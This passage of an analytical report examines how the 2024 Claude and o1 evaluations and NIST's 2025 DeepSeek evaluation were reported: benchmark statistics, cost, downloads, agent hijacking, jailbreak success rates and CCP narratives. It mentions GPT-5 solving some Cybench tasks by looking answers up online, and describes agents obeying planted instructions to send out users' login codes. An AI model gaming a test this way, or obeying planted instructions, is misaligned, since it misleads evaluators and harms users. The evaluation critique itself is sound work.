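The 36% may have been copied into the wrong line, since it is also o1's apprentice-level score for finding weaknesses, one of the skills UK AISI reported separately. It would also fit five out of 14, the number of apprentice tasks in November. Alternatively, the 46% in the summary may be Claude's score, repeated for o1 by mistake. The number of tasks could also be wrong. Elsewhere in the same section, three models each score 60% on three tasks, where the only possible scores are 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%.

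In the post, o1 scores ten points below Claude. If o1's correct score is 46%, the two models tied. If it is near 36%, o1 was one or two tasks behind. The current version of the post still gives 36% and has no correction notice.

The institutes also retested the November models as reference models in December, and many scores changed.

| Model | Cybench tasks solved, November | Cybench tasks solved, December | MLAgentBench, November | MLAgentBench, December |
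|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgraded Claude | 13 | 14 | 57% | 49% |
| Older Claude | 14 | 13 | 46% | 30% |
| o1-preview | 14 | 14 | Not tested | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 12 | 11 | 34% | 24% |

The GPT-4o figure of 34% is the average of its nine task scores. The total printed in the November table is 22.5%, which appears to be another mistake.

Rerunning the Cybench tests reversed the one-task gap between the two versions of Claude in the November post, which suggests that the gap was not reliable. At the apprentice level, the upgraded Claude went from 36% to 46%, or from five of 14 tasks to six of 13. In November, US AISI and UK AISI named one apprentice-level task, "SQL Injection 3", that the upgraded Claude solved and the older one failed, but in December they listed it among the tasks that both versions solved. The older Claude may therefore have been able to solve the one task that separated them.

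The institutes do not explain these changes. In November they had tested a pre-release version of the upgraded Claude, and by December they could use the public one. This difference cannot explain the changes for the older Claude and GPT-4o, because the same dated versions of those models appear in both reports. Changes to the tests may explain more. Staff had adapted their agents to handle o1's faulty tool use. On MLAgentBench they raised the limit from 60 messages to 100 and limited tool running time to two hours. They also appear to have dropped a house-price prediction task. The December text still mentions nine tasks, but the table lists eight and the averages match those eight. Chance probably explains some of the Cybench changes.

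The older Claude's MLAgentBench score fell 16 points from November to December, more than the gap between it and the upgraded Claude in November. Dropping the house-price task explains only about two points of that fall. Scores from the two posts are therefore not comparable. Comparing the upgraded Claude's 57% from November with o1's 48% from December would make o1 look clearly worse, but the upgraded Claude scored 49% in the December test.

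In the December retest, the newer Claude also led the older version by 19 points on MLAgentBench. A paired test across the eight tasks gives a p-value of about 0.02, so the improvement that US AISI could not confirm in November was probably real.

### Where the institutes put their warnings

Each post has one sentence about statistical uncertainty. It comes before the findings and warns that "smaller differences" may fall within the margins of error. In the technical reports, the institutes often discuss a result's uncertainty right beside it. The standard errors in this table treat the two models' scores as independent.

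| Result | Gap in the post | Standard error of the gap | Comment beside the result in the technical report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Cybench | 2.5 points behind | About 11 | "smaller than measurement error" |
| Claude, apprentice tasks | 7 points ahead | About 18 | Within the margin of error, for finding weaknesses |
| Claude, MLAgentBench | 9 points ahead | About 9 | "no statistically significant improvement" |
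| o1, Cybench | 10 points ahead | About 11 | No comment, but standard errors in the table |
| o1, apprentice tasks | 10 points behind | About 20 | Within the margin of error, for finding and exploiting weaknesses |
| o1, MLAgentBench | 1 point behind | About 8 | "similar" |

The posts do not say how small a "smaller" difference is. On the unpaired calculation, all ten gaps in the two posts are under one and a half standard errors, so the warning applies to all of them, though a reader would probably assume that it covers a gap of 2.5 points and not one of 9 or 10. Pairing strengthens the case for o1's lead in hacking and its deficit in software, but readers could not have known from the posts that these two gaps were more reliable than the rest.

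UK AISI is also more cautious about small numbers of tasks in the technical report than in the post. For network operations, US AISI and UK AISI write that there were too few apprentice-level tasks to "draw robust conclusions" about harder problems. The only UK AISI hacking result in either post is for apprentice-level tasks, and it is based on 13 or 14 tasks. Both posts omit the result for non-experts, which is based on 29.

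The table has no comment on significance for o1's Cybench result, which needed one most. The institutes write that o1 "strictly outperformed all reference models", meaning it solved everything the others solved and more. That is accurate for these 40 tasks, but without a comment on significance it reads as a firmer verdict than four extra tasks can support.

Most of the warnings were lost before the posts were written. In both technical reports, each group of tests opens with a list of findings that gives the percentages without comment. Most of the figures in the posts probably came from these lists. The mistaken 48% for MLAgentBench, for example, is in both the list and the post but not in the table of results.

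For the hacking tests, the posts could have conveyed the uncertainty without statistics by giving counts. "5 of 14 tasks, against 4" is about as short as "36%, against 29%", and it shows that the two models were only one task apart. MLAgentBench has no such counts, but the institutes had already written that Claude's lead there was not statistically significant, and they could have repeated that in the post.

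## What the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation said about performance, cost and adoption

In its evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI gave the kind of overall verdict that the institutes had avoided in 2024. NIST states in the first sentence of the press release that DeepSeek's models "lag behind U.S. models in performance, cost, security and adoption". The press release doesn't identify any single American model that beats DeepSeek on every count. CAISI compared DeepSeek's performance with that of the strongest American models and its cost with that of a small, cheap one. NIST gives no adoption figure for any American model.

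### How CAISI set up the tests

CAISI tested R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1, which DeepSeek released in August 2025, two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-5. It compared them with GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4, which it treats as frontier models, as well as the smaller GPT-5-mini and the downloadable gpt-oss. DeepSeek had since released models newer than V3.1, according to a news article on the evaluation carried by the cryptocurrency site CryptoRank.

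The evaluation used 19 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). Thirteen measured performance, which leaves six for security and censorship. Some were public, and CAISI built others with universities and other federal agencies. The technical report is 69 pages long, according to Mireles's *U.S. NIST Report on DeepSeek* (2025).

An evaluator has to decide how long an agent may work on a task. In 2024 the institutes mostly limited the number of messages, but the DeepSeek report defines a different unit, the "weighted token". Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, and companies charge by the token. CAISI still used this unit in 2026, when it limited DeepSeek V4 Pro to 500,000 weighted tokens on a set of programming tasks. A token limit is probably fairer than a message limit, because one model may write ten times as much in a message as another. But a model that reasons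 at length may run out of tokens before it finishes.

In 2024 the institutes used reference models to judge what a new model added to those already available, so it was reassuring if the new model lagged behind. In 2025 CAISI had instructions to assess both American and "adversary" systems, so it treated the American reference models as competitors, and the same finding became evidence of a national lead.

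In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford criticizes CAISI's choice of competitors and asks why it left out other open models such as Llama, Mistral and Falcon. Hartford makes uncensored open models himself and calls the evaluation a "hit piece", so he is not a neutral observer. He is also partly wrong, because CAISI did include gpt-oss, which is an open model. But CAISI included only one open American model and none from a third country, so it is hard to tell whether DeepSeek's results reflect its nationality, its openness or its budget. Adding Mistral, which is French, would have helped.

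### "Over 20% more tasks"

NIST writes that the performance gap is largest in software engineering and cyber, where the best American model "solves over 20% more tasks" than V3.1. This could mean a relative difference of 20% or a difference of 20 percentage points. If V3.1 solves 50 tasks out of 100, the American model solves over 60 on the first reading and over 70 on the second.

NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, a December 2025 page about another Chinese model, contains the scores that settle the question. It gives results for eight benchmarks and refers readers to the DeepSeek report for the method. The last two columns below are derived from those scores.

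| Benchmark | Best US model | DeepSeek V3.1 | gpt-oss | US lead over V3.1, in points | US lead over V3.1, in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench (cyber) | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 36.7 | 42.2 | 30.0 | 82 |
| Cybench (cyber) | 73.5 (GPT-5) | 40.0 | 49.5 | 33.5 | 84 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 54.8 | 42.6 | 11.9 | 22 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 90.2 (Opus 4) | 89.0 | 85.5 | 1.2 | 1 |
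| MMMLU (knowledge, many languages) | 87.7 (GPT-5) | 82.2 | 77.7 | 5.5 | 7 |
| GPQA (science) | 86.9 (GPT-5) | 79.3 | 71.2 | 7.6 | 10 |
| SMT 2025 (mathematics) | 91.8 (GPT-5) | 86.2 | 82.3 | 5.6 | 6 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 91.9 (GPT-5) | 77.6 | 72.9 | 14.3 | 18 |

On SWE-bench Verified, where an agent must fix real faults in open-source software, Opus 4 completes 22% more tasks, but its lead is only about 12 percentage points. NIST's figure of 20 was therefore almost certainly per cent, not points. Press accounts fit this reading. i-HLS, a security news site, reports up to 80% more tasks, and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* gives a range of 20% to 80%. No lead in the table is larger than 34 points, so the 80% must also be a relative figure.

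The public wording, "over 20%", describes the best American models' lead over DeepSeek in software fairly well, but it understates their lead in hacking, which is about four times as large on both cyber benchmarks.

The cyber gap is also too large to put down to the choice of tasks. The table has no margins of error, but Cybench has 40 tasks, which is enough to set a limit on them. If a model's average score is p, as a fraction of 1, the standard error can be at most about

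$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{40}}$$

The standard error is 7.7 points for V3.1 and 7.0 for GPT-5, so the standard error of the difference is at most about 10 points. GPT-5's lead is more than three times that, whereas none of the gaps in the 2024 posts reached one and a half times the corresponding figure. If CAISI ran all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, the standard error of the software gap is about 3 points, and Opus 4's 12-point lead is about four times that.

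One problem with the Cybench scores does favour an American model. In a separate review of records of the agents' work, CAISI found three cases in which GPT-5 solved a Cybench task by looking up the answer online, and none for Opus 4, R1 or R1-0528. Even if all three cases counted towards GPT-5's score, they added at most 7.5 points, and without those points GPT-5 would still lead V3.1 by 26.

In the table, "the best U.S. model" is GPT-5 on five benchmarks and Opus 4 on three. On SWE-bench, the software claim of "over 20%" holds only for Opus 4, because GPT-5 solved just 15% more of the tasks than V3.1 did. But Opus 4 scored lower than V3.1 on the science benchmark and both mathematics benchmarks, by 11 points on one of them. By contrast, NIST names V3.1 as the best DeepSeek model throughout, although R1-0528 beat it by two points or less on GPQA and SMT 2025.

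Whether the gap is "largest" in software and cyber depends on how it is measured. The cyber gap is much larger than the others in both percentage points and relative terms. The case for software is weaker, because the gap on the OTIS-AIME mathematics questions is larger in points than the gap on SWE-bench. The percentage of tasks solved also hides differences near the top of the scale. V3.1 got about 22% of the mathematics questions wrong and GPT-5 about 8%, so V3.1 made nearly three times as many mistakes, whereas on SWE-bench it failed only about a third more tasks than Opus 4.

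The models performed similarly on general knowledge. When V3.1 launched, Fortune (2025) reported that experts said it matched GPT-5 on some benchmarks. CAISI's results partly support this, since the two models scored less than a point apart on MMLU-Pro. Hartford's summary that DeepSeek's models do "slightly worse on certain benchmarks" fits these results but not the hacking results.

DeepSeek V3.1 beat gpt-oss on six of the eight benchmarks and lost on the two cyber ones. Someone who wanted a model to download and run for work other than security would have found the Chinese one stronger on these tests. In the heading of its performance finding, NIST accurately writes that DeepSeek lags behind "the best U.S. reference models". In the bullet points and first sentence of the press release, it writes only "U.S. models", which CAISI's scores contradict as a general statement.

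Hartford also objects to the private benchmarks because outsiders cannot reproduce the results. This is a real drawback, especially when a government agency is judging a foreign company. But a model cannot look up the answers to an unpublished test, and GPT-5's behaviour on Cybench shows why that matters. The objection also does little to weaken the performance claim, because the American lead is clear on both Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, which are public.

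### The model that cost 35% less

NIST headed its cost finding "DeepSeek models cost more to use than comparable U.S. models". The evidence under that heading is that "one U.S. reference model" roughly matched V3.1's results on the 13 performance benchmarks for 35% less money on average. NIST does not say there which of the four American models this was, but Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5-mini.

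The cost evidence compares one American model with one Chinese model, but NIST's heading makes both plural. The first sentence of the press release also drops the word "comparable" and says that DeepSeek lags behind American models in cost. Neither the heading nor that sentence mentions that the cheaper American model is not one of those that beat DeepSeek on performance.

CAISI measured what it costs to get the work done, which Daily Security Review describes as an end-to-end comparison. The usual alternative is to compare the prices that companies charge per million tokens. Those prices can mislead, because models differ in how many tokens they use on the same job. In its simplest form, the cost of a task is

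$$\text{cost} = T_{\text{in}} \times P_{\text{in}} + T_{\text{out}} \times P_{\text{out}}$$

where T is the number of tokens the model reads (in) or writes (out), and P is the price of each.

A model can cost more per token than another but no more per task if it uses fewer tokens. In April 2026, LLM Stats' *Model Comparison* listed R1 at $0.55 per million tokens read and $2.19 per million written, and GPT-5-mini at $0.25 and $2.00. For a hypothetical task in which each model reads 30,000 tokens and writes 10,000, R1 would cost 3.8 cents and GPT-5-mini 2.8 cents, or 28% less. If R1 could do the same task while writing only 5,000 tokens, its cost would fall to 2.7 cents, about the same as GPT-5-mini's.

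On token price alone, GPT-5-mini would have beaten R1 too. The ranking depends on which American model is chosen. Fortune described V3.1 at its launch as "strategically priced to undercut" the full-sized GPT-5. That is consistent with CAISI's finding about GPT-5-mini, but a reader who saw both could easily think one of them must be wrong.

In *Two Loops*, a later working paper of the US government's U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, Luong (2026) writes that most Chinese developers charge "far less to use high-end products" than their global competitors. This seems to contradict NIST, but the comparison is again different. Luong is writing about what companies charge for their best products, while CAISI calculated the cost of a given level of performance and found that a smaller American model provided it for less. CAISI's measure is the better one for a buyer who only needs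 that level of performance.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, also argues for measuring cost by the task, calling cost per task the "true north star metric" for pricing. In its example, one Anthropic model may cost five times as much per token as another but makes up much of the difference by using fewer tokens. Hartford dismisses NIST's cost finding as a claim that DeepSeek's models "allegedly cost more per token", with no method given. He has misread it, since NIST's wording is about the cost of performing at a similar level.

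Another objection, which is harder to answer, comes from an article carried by MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. According to the article, CAISI based the comparison on API prices, the rates that companies charge for using a model over the internet. The article points out that anyone can instead install DeepSeek's models on their own machines, which isn't possible with closed American models. Running a large model this way requires expensive hardware, but the cost then depends on how heavily the owner uses that hardware, not on DeepSeek's prices.

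Many people who use DeepSeek over the internet do not pay DeepSeek's prices either. In an analysis about four months after R1's release, SemiAnalysis found users moving from DeepSeek's own service to other companies that host the same models, even though DeepSeek's was apparently very cheap. It explains that a host can, for example, lower a model's price per token by accepting slower responses. One model can therefore have several prices, and the 35% saving applies to one set of them. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights locally, so it presumably calculated its cost figures for V3.1 from listed prices rather than from what it spent.

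NIST also does not say how CAISI calculated the average. Averaging the percentage saving on each of the 13 benchmarks would give a short quiz as much weight as a long programming job, while adding up the total spending would give the long jobs most of the weight. With either method, GPT-5-mini could be much cheaper on some benchmarks and more expensive on others. The press release and the table on the Kimi page omit GPT-5-mini's scores, so readers of those pages cannot check that the two models performed "at a similar level".

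MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reversed the comparison incorrectly when it reported that DeepSeek cost 35% more. If GPT-5-mini does a job for $65 and V3.1 does it for $100, GPT-5-mini costs 35% less, but V3.1 costs 54% more.

The cost finding is believable for GPT-5-mini and V3.1 at the prices CAISI used, but it is poor evidence that Chinese models in general cost more. It also soon went out of date. When CAISI compared costs again in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than its American counterpart on five of seven benchmarks.

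### Lagging in adoption while downloads rise elevenfold

NIST states that DeepSeek lags in adoption and also that downloads of its models have risen nearly 1,000% since January 2025. Both can be true, because the first claim is about the level of use and the second is about growth. For example, a developer whose downloads rise 1,000%, from 1 million to 11 million, is still far behind a rival whose downloads rise 20%, from 50 million to 60 million.

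The press release gives a figure only for the growth in downloads, not for the totals. The article that MEXC carried reports that American companies still had the most downloads overall. NIST's later page on Kimi K2 supports this indirectly. According to that page, Kimi K2 had 10% as many downloads in its first month as R1 had in its own, and less than 5% as many as gpt-oss. So gpt-oss had at least roughly twice as many first-month downloads as R1. That comparison slightly favours gpt-oss, which came out later in the year, when more people may have been downloading models.

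Of the four American models in the evaluation, only gpt-oss can be downloaded, so download counts cannot show how DeepSeek's adoption compares with that of GPT-5, GPT-5-mini or Opus 4. That comparison would require the number of people who use each service or the number of tokens each service processes.

Even for open models, downloads are an uncertain sign of use. A single download may come from a student who tries the model once or a company that uses it to serve thousands of customers. Automated systems can download the same files repeatedly, and people who use DeepSeek's own app don't download the weights at all. SemiAnalysis looked instead at the use of R1 and V3 through other companies' hosting services, and found that it had grown nearly twentyfold since R1's release. Over the same period, DeepSeek's own share of its models' traffic fell every month.

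NIST does not explain in the press release what the 1,000% refers to. If it refers to monthly downloads, interest in DeepSeek rose about elevenfold. If it refers to total downloads to date, the figure could only have gone up, and the percentage depends heavily on the starting number. January 2025 was also the month R1 came out, so the starting number may come from a time when few people outside the field had heard of DeepSeek.

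NIST also makes a causal claim, that R1's release "has driven adoption of PRC models across the AI ecosystem". The only figure it gives is for DeepSeek's own downloads, which do not show what happened to other Chinese models. The MEXC article reports that downloads of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, rose by 135%, and that developers had shared more modified versions of Qwen on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, than of Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI models combined. Luong puts the number of such versions at more than 100,000 by March 2026 and describes Qwen's as the largest family on the site. R1 may have drawn attention to Chinese models as a group, but Qwen's growth could equally be the result of Alibaba's own efforts.

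Derivatives are arguably the better measure of influence, since a person who modifies a model has at least used it. By that measure Alibaba had overtaken the American companies, so it is too simple to say that American models led in adoption.

Hartford also objects that NIST counts local downloads as growing use while warning about national security. When someone runs the weights on their own computer, he argues, no data goes to China. He is right that download counts don't show how many people send data to DeepSeek's servers. But data transfer is only one possible risk, and a downloaded model can still follow malicious instructions hidden in an e-mail.

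### Which of the 2024 caveats remained

The institutes opened both of their 2024 summary posts with caveats about limited time, margins of error and the purpose of the comparisons. The DeepSeek press release contains none of these caveats, and its findings come right after a description of the tests and CAISI's mandate.

i-HLS reports that NIST called the results preliminary and limited to the conditions of the tests, and Daily Security Review also describes them as preliminary. Both outlets presumably took this caveat from the technical report, since the press release doesn't include it. The press release and the report therefore differ more than the short and long versions did in 2024, when even the short posts called the findings preliminary.

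The largest change is that the 2025 evaluation made a comparison of capabilities its headline, although the institutes had written in 2024 that their tests "cannot provide a reliable comparison of capabilities". CAISI had some grounds for more confidence. It measured cost, and one reason for the 2024 disclaimer was that the earlier tests ignored price. The gaps in cyber were also far larger than any in the 2024 posts. The other reason for the disclaimer, that an agent's software may suit some models better than others, still applied. It matters most for the software and cyber benchmarks, where NIST reports the largest American lead.

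The warning that the results do not show whether a model is "safe or appropriate for release" was less relevant in 2025 because DeepSeek's models were already public. A reworded version could still have been useful to companies deciding whether to build on V3.1. They face much the same question as a developer deciding whether to release a model, and they cannot answer it from benchmark scores alone.

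In 2024 the institutes had also stated that naming a product did not amount to a government recommendation. NIST may have left GPT-5-mini's name out of the cost finding to avoid appearing to recommend it. Without the name, readers of the press release could not tell which of the four American models was cheaper, while NIST used the second paragraph to quote the Commerce Secretary's advice against relying on any foreign AI.

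## What the DeepSeek evaluation said about security, censorship and national security

NIST's press release on DeepSeek reports three results on security and censorship. Agents running on a DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than those running on American models to follow an attacker's instructions. The same DeepSeek model answered 94% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models did. The release gives rates only for the jailbreak result. It gives the other two as ratios, which don't show how often the models failed.

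TechRepublic's account of the evaluation includes some of the missing rates. They warrant some caution, because the same article says DeepSeek downloads grew by more than 1,000%, while NIST says "nearly 1,000%". In the table, the average ratio for hijacking comes from NIST, and the other ratios and gaps are calculated from the rates.

| Test | DeepSeek model | DeepSeek rate | US rate | Gap in points | Ratio |
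|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent hijacking, average | R1-0528 | Not in the press release | Not in the press release | Unknown | 12 |
| Agent hijacking, theft of login codes | R1 | 37% | 4% | 33 | 9 |
| Jailbreaking | R1-0528 | 94% | 8% | 86 | 12 |
| Misleading CCP narratives, in English | V3.1 | 5% | 2–3% | 2–3 | 1.7–2.5 |
| Misleading CCP narratives, in Chinese | V3.1 | 12% | 2–3% | 9–10 | 4–6 |

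### Agent hijacking: 12 times an unknown rate

A ratio of 12 puts an upper limit on the American rate but no lower one. If American agents followed planted instructions at a rate p, the DeepSeek rate was 12p. No rate can exceed 100%, so

$$12p \le 1 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \le \frac{1}{12} \approx 8.3\%$$

Below that limit, the same ratio could mean very different levels of risk. Out of 1,000 e-mails with planted instructions, a DeepSeek agent might obey 960 and an American one 80, or they might obey 12 and 1. An agent that obeys 960 would be unsafe to use on mail from strangers, but a company might accept one that obeys 12 for low-stakes work.

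The one task for which TechRepublic gives rates suggests that the problem is serious. R1 tried to send out a user's login codes in 37% of tests, against 4% for American models. The American rate isn't negligible either, because an attacker can try again. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance, 25 attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.96^{25} \approx 64\%$$

Repeating an attack on the same agent raises the success rate less than it would if the attempts were independent. Weights & Biases, a company that makes tools for AI developers, summarises earlier work in which US AISI repeated its hijacking attacks. The average success rate rose from 57% to 80%, about what two independent attempts would have achieved.

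In its press release, NIST does not give the number of trials or explain how CAISI calculated the average, and both affect the ratio. Suppose attacks succeed against a DeepSeek agent 37% of the time on one task and 20% on another, and against an American agent 4% and 1% of the time. The two ratios are about 9 and 20, which average nearly 15, but dividing the combined rates gives about 11. Small American rates also make the ratio unstable. If 36 of 100 attacks succeed against DeepSeek and 3 of 100 against American models, the ratio is 12. If two more attacks on the American models succeeded, the ratio would fall to about 7, but the gap would only shrink from 33 percentage points to 31.

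CAISI later described the result without a ratio, writing in a 2026 post on hijacking that DeepSeek's models "remain more vulnerable than leading U.S. models". This wording is safer but doesn't indicate the size of the difference. The press release could have given the two average rates in no more space than "12 times more likely", and developers would have known how often to expect hijacking.

NIST used R1-0528 for this comparison because it was DeepSeek's most secure model, a choice that favours DeepSeek in one respect. V3.1, which NIST calls DeepSeek's best-performing model, was therefore easier to hijack. A company that chose V3.1 for its scores would face a larger risk than a reader of the press release would expect.

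NIST compares R1-0528 with American "frontier" models, a term that probably covers only GPT-5 and Opus 4 and leaves out gpt-oss, the one open American model evaluated. If so, the result is good evidence that a company would be safer with GPT-5 or Opus 4 than with R1-0528, but it is little evidence of whether an American open model would be safer than a Chinese one.

The choice of attacks matters too. If every model faces the same fixed set, part of any gap in results could come from which models the attacks were originally written for. In a 2026 assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, CAISI says it tried 31 public attacks on each model, used separate trials to pick the most effective one for each, and reported that attack's success rate with a standard error.

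### Jailbreaking: 94% against 8%

This is the clearest of the three security and censorship findings because the press release gives both rates. It is also the largest, and sampling error could not plausibly explain the 86-point gap. TechRepublic gives ranges of 95–100% for DeepSeek and 5–12% for American models. R1-0528's 94% falls just below the DeepSeek range, which may describe the other two DeepSeek models or separate categories of request.

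Fortune (2025) had reported a similar result from outside researchers in February 2025. A team from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania tried 50 common jailbreak prompts on R1, and it blocked none. Other leading models showed at least partial resistance. A model that blocks 6% of such prompts on average would have about a 5% chance of blocking none of 50, so this result is roughly compatible with CAISI's result for the later version.

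Jailbreaking and hijacking put different people at risk but are easy to confuse. In *New Major Study Suggests DeepSeek Still Lags Behind Top American Models* (2025), a brief from FDD, a Washington research institute on national security, Jack Burnham writes that testers could easily compel "compliance with overtly malicious user queries". His examples are stealing passwords and running malware, but NIST lists these under hijacking, where the user has asked for nothing malicious.

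The 94% and 8% figures may describe somewhat different kinds of product. CAISI ran DeepSeek's weights on its own machines but could reach GPT-5 and Opus 4 only through their developers' services, where a company can add filters around the model. Some of the American models' advantage may come from such filters. A business can add its own filters to DeepSeek, and Hartford recommends a guard model, a separate model that screens both requests and answers. The test therefore measures DeepSeek before a developer adds any protection.

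The comparison hardly matters for a criminal who runs the model at home, because people who host an open model themselves can get around its safeguards, as CAISI notes in its GLM-5.2 assessment. Hartford's own uncensored models show that this is practical. This applies to gpt-oss too, however well it resists a jailbreak. The finding matters most to a company that offers a chatbot to the public and doesn't want strangers to get criminal advice from it.

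Hartford says that gpt-oss is "hilariously easy to jailbreak", but he gives no figures. NIST compares R1-0528 with "U.S. reference models" here, which would normally mean all four. If gpt-oss was among them, TechRepublic's range suggests that it answered at most 12% of the requests under CAISI's technique. A different technique might still work on it.

### Four times as many narratives

CAISI asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, in English and Chinese, according to i-HLS. NIST counts narratives that are "inaccurate and misleading", so a model could accurately describe the Chinese government's view, or present it as one side's opinion, without the answer being counted.

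The fourfold ratio fits V3.1's answers in Chinese much better than its answers in English. In Chinese, V3.1 gave misleading party narratives in 12% of responses, about four times the upper figure for American models, 3%. In English it did so in 5%, roughly double the American rate. If each question produced one answer per language, V3.1 gave about 23 misleading answers in Chinese and 10 in English, while a typical American model gave four to six in each. The gap is more than three standard errors in Chinese but between one and two in English, so the English gap could be due to chance.

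According to TechRepublic, DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives in about one in twenty English answers and one in eight Chinese answers. i-HLS writes that DeepSeek's answers "consistently reflected" party narratives in both languages, and readers who don't know the rates could easily imagine something much worse.

These low rates do not prove that the models are otherwise candid, because a model can also censor by refusing to answer or leaving out an event, which a count of false narratives would miss. CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, used a broader measure and found higher rates. It asked Chinese models about human rights, opposition movements and minorities in other countries. On politically sensitive topics, DeepSeek switched to CCP messaging in about one answer in four. CCP framing also depended heavily on language, rising from 24%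 in English to 59% in another language. The two studies' rates do not conflict, because they measure different things, but the CEIAS results suggest that CAISI's questions, which were all about China, would miss some of the effect.

Hartford argues that a model trained on Chinese data will naturally reflect Chinese perspectives, and that this is not a security vulnerability. He also complains that CAISI did not test American models for American bias. CAISI asked American models the CCP questions too, but questions about CCP narratives cannot detect American ones. The criticism is fair if the aim was to find the least biased model, but CAISI was given the narrower task of looking for party talking points in Chinese models.

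TechRepublic adds that because CAISI ran the models locally, the bias appears to be in the weights, not in a filter around them. Moving DeepSeek to an American host would therefore not remove the bias. A model's maker could use such bias to influence what people read without collecting their data.

### From "may pose a risk" to "dangerous and shortsighted"

The claims about national security become stronger from one part of the publication to the next. The technical report allows for very modest ones. According to MeriTalk, CAISI writes there that including models does not "assert their superiority over any other model on any specific task or in general" and that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations".

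In the body of the press release, NIST writes that the evaluation "notes" that shortcomings in security and censorship "may pose a risk to application developers, consumers and U.S. national security". This is the only statement about national security that NIST attributes to the evaluation. The next sentence of the release begins "Despite these risks", which treats the possible risk as an actual one. The headline, which says that CAISI "Finds Shortcomings and Risks", also omits "may".

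In the second paragraph, before the hedged sentence, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick goes much further. He says the report "is clear that American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind". He adds that the weakness "isn't just technical" and shows why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". His claim of dominance is hard to reconcile with CAISI's statement that it does not assert any model's superiority. That disclaimer is itself odd, since CAISI found that GPT-5 solved nearly twice as many Cybench tasks as V3.1. Even so, Lutnick was not entitled to call the report clear on a point that CAISI disclaims.

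Lutnick also extends the finding from DeepSeek to all foreign AI. CAISI tested three models from one Chinese company and no other foreign models. Even if DeepSeek's models were as dangerous as he says, the results would not show that US businesses should avoid models from other countries.

The word "adversary" comes from CAISI's mandate of June 2025, which NIST repeats in the press release. When presenting the results, NIST calls the models Chinese, or "from the PRC". Lutnick's phrase "American vs. adversary AI" applies the label to the models themselves. The label more plausibly refers to the government's view of China, but a reader who sees it beside "security shortcomings" could easily take it to imply espionage, as Hartford does.

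NIST also treats censorship as a possible threat to national security. The AI Action Plan discusses censorship under free speech, but its national-security instruction covers foreign influence, so CAISI had some basis for linking censorship to national security. Data on how many Americans use DeepSeek for political information, and on whether its answers change their minds, would help support that link, but a count of misleading answers to 190 questions can't establish either.

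### Developers, consumers and the state

NIST names developers, consumers and national security in a single phrase, but the tests provide very unequal evidence about them, and it is strongest for developers. Suppose a company uses R1-0528 to build an assistant that reads customers' e-mail and can open internal files. CAISI's hijacking test closely resembles that use, and the model's much higher rate of following planted instructions is a good reason to choose another. The company can lower the risk by restricting what the assistant may open or send. CAISI ran its tests in a simulated environment, so they show what the agents attempted but not how much would get past a real company's defences.

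Consumers face some of the same risk through products that other people build. Someone who asks political questions may also get a misleading answer, more often in Chinese than in English. The best-known worry about DeepSeek's app is where users' data goes, which CAISI could not measure because it tested local weights. Hartford accepts that DeepSeek's own service sends data to China, but points out that when another company hosts the model, privacy depends on that company.

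For the state, several things must happen between a poor test score and any harm. An important organisation has to run an agent on DeepSeek and give it access to something valuable. A hostile actor has to get instructions to that agent, the agent has to obey them, and the organisation's other defences have to fail. Roughly,

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{use}) \times P(\text{attack arrives}) \times P(\text{agent obeys}) \times P(\text{defences fail})$$

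where each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened. CAISI measured something close to the third term. If the other terms are equal for two models, a twelvefold difference in obedience means a twelvefold difference in risk. The overall risk could still be tiny or alarming, depending on the other terms. The press release has some evidence on use, in the rise in downloads, but none on the rest. NIST moves from the test results to national security without setting out these steps.

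A criminal gang or any government could hijack a model this way, whereas a backdoor would give Beijing special access. CAISI's mandate includes looking for backdoors, and NIST reports none in the press release. Hartford says the report contains no evidence of malicious code or of models sending data out. He invites readers to run the weights at home and watch their network traffic. This test would reveal a program that sends data out unprompted, but not a model that writes slightly worse code for certain users.

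Members of Congress have relied mostly on other grounds to argue that DeepSeek is a national security risk. In April 2025, before CAISI's evaluation, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) called DeepSeek "a profound threat to our nation's security". It argued that the app sends data to China, that Chinese law shapes the model's answers, and that DeepSeek appears to have used stolen American technology. CAISI's narrative test supports part of the claim about the model's answers. The claims about data and theft don't rely on CAISI's benchmarks, which provide no evidence for them.

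The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) later argued that dependence on Chinese models is a risk. It compares them to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Removing that equipment then cost billions of dollars. By this reasoning, a model could be a national risk even if it passed every jailbreak test. The committee also warns that the security of Chinese models may differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This worry about hidden behaviour is reasonable, but it cannot support a claim that CAISI's ordinary tests have detected such behaviour.

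### The contrast with Claude in 2024

Ten months before the DeepSeek evaluation, the American and British institutes reported that jailbreaks routinely got past the upgraded Claude's safeguards, including on 98% of harmful requests in one British test. The institutes called this consistent with earlier research on other AI systems and did not mention national security. In the 2025 DeepSeek evaluation, NIST presented a similar weakness as a difference between countries and a possible national risk.

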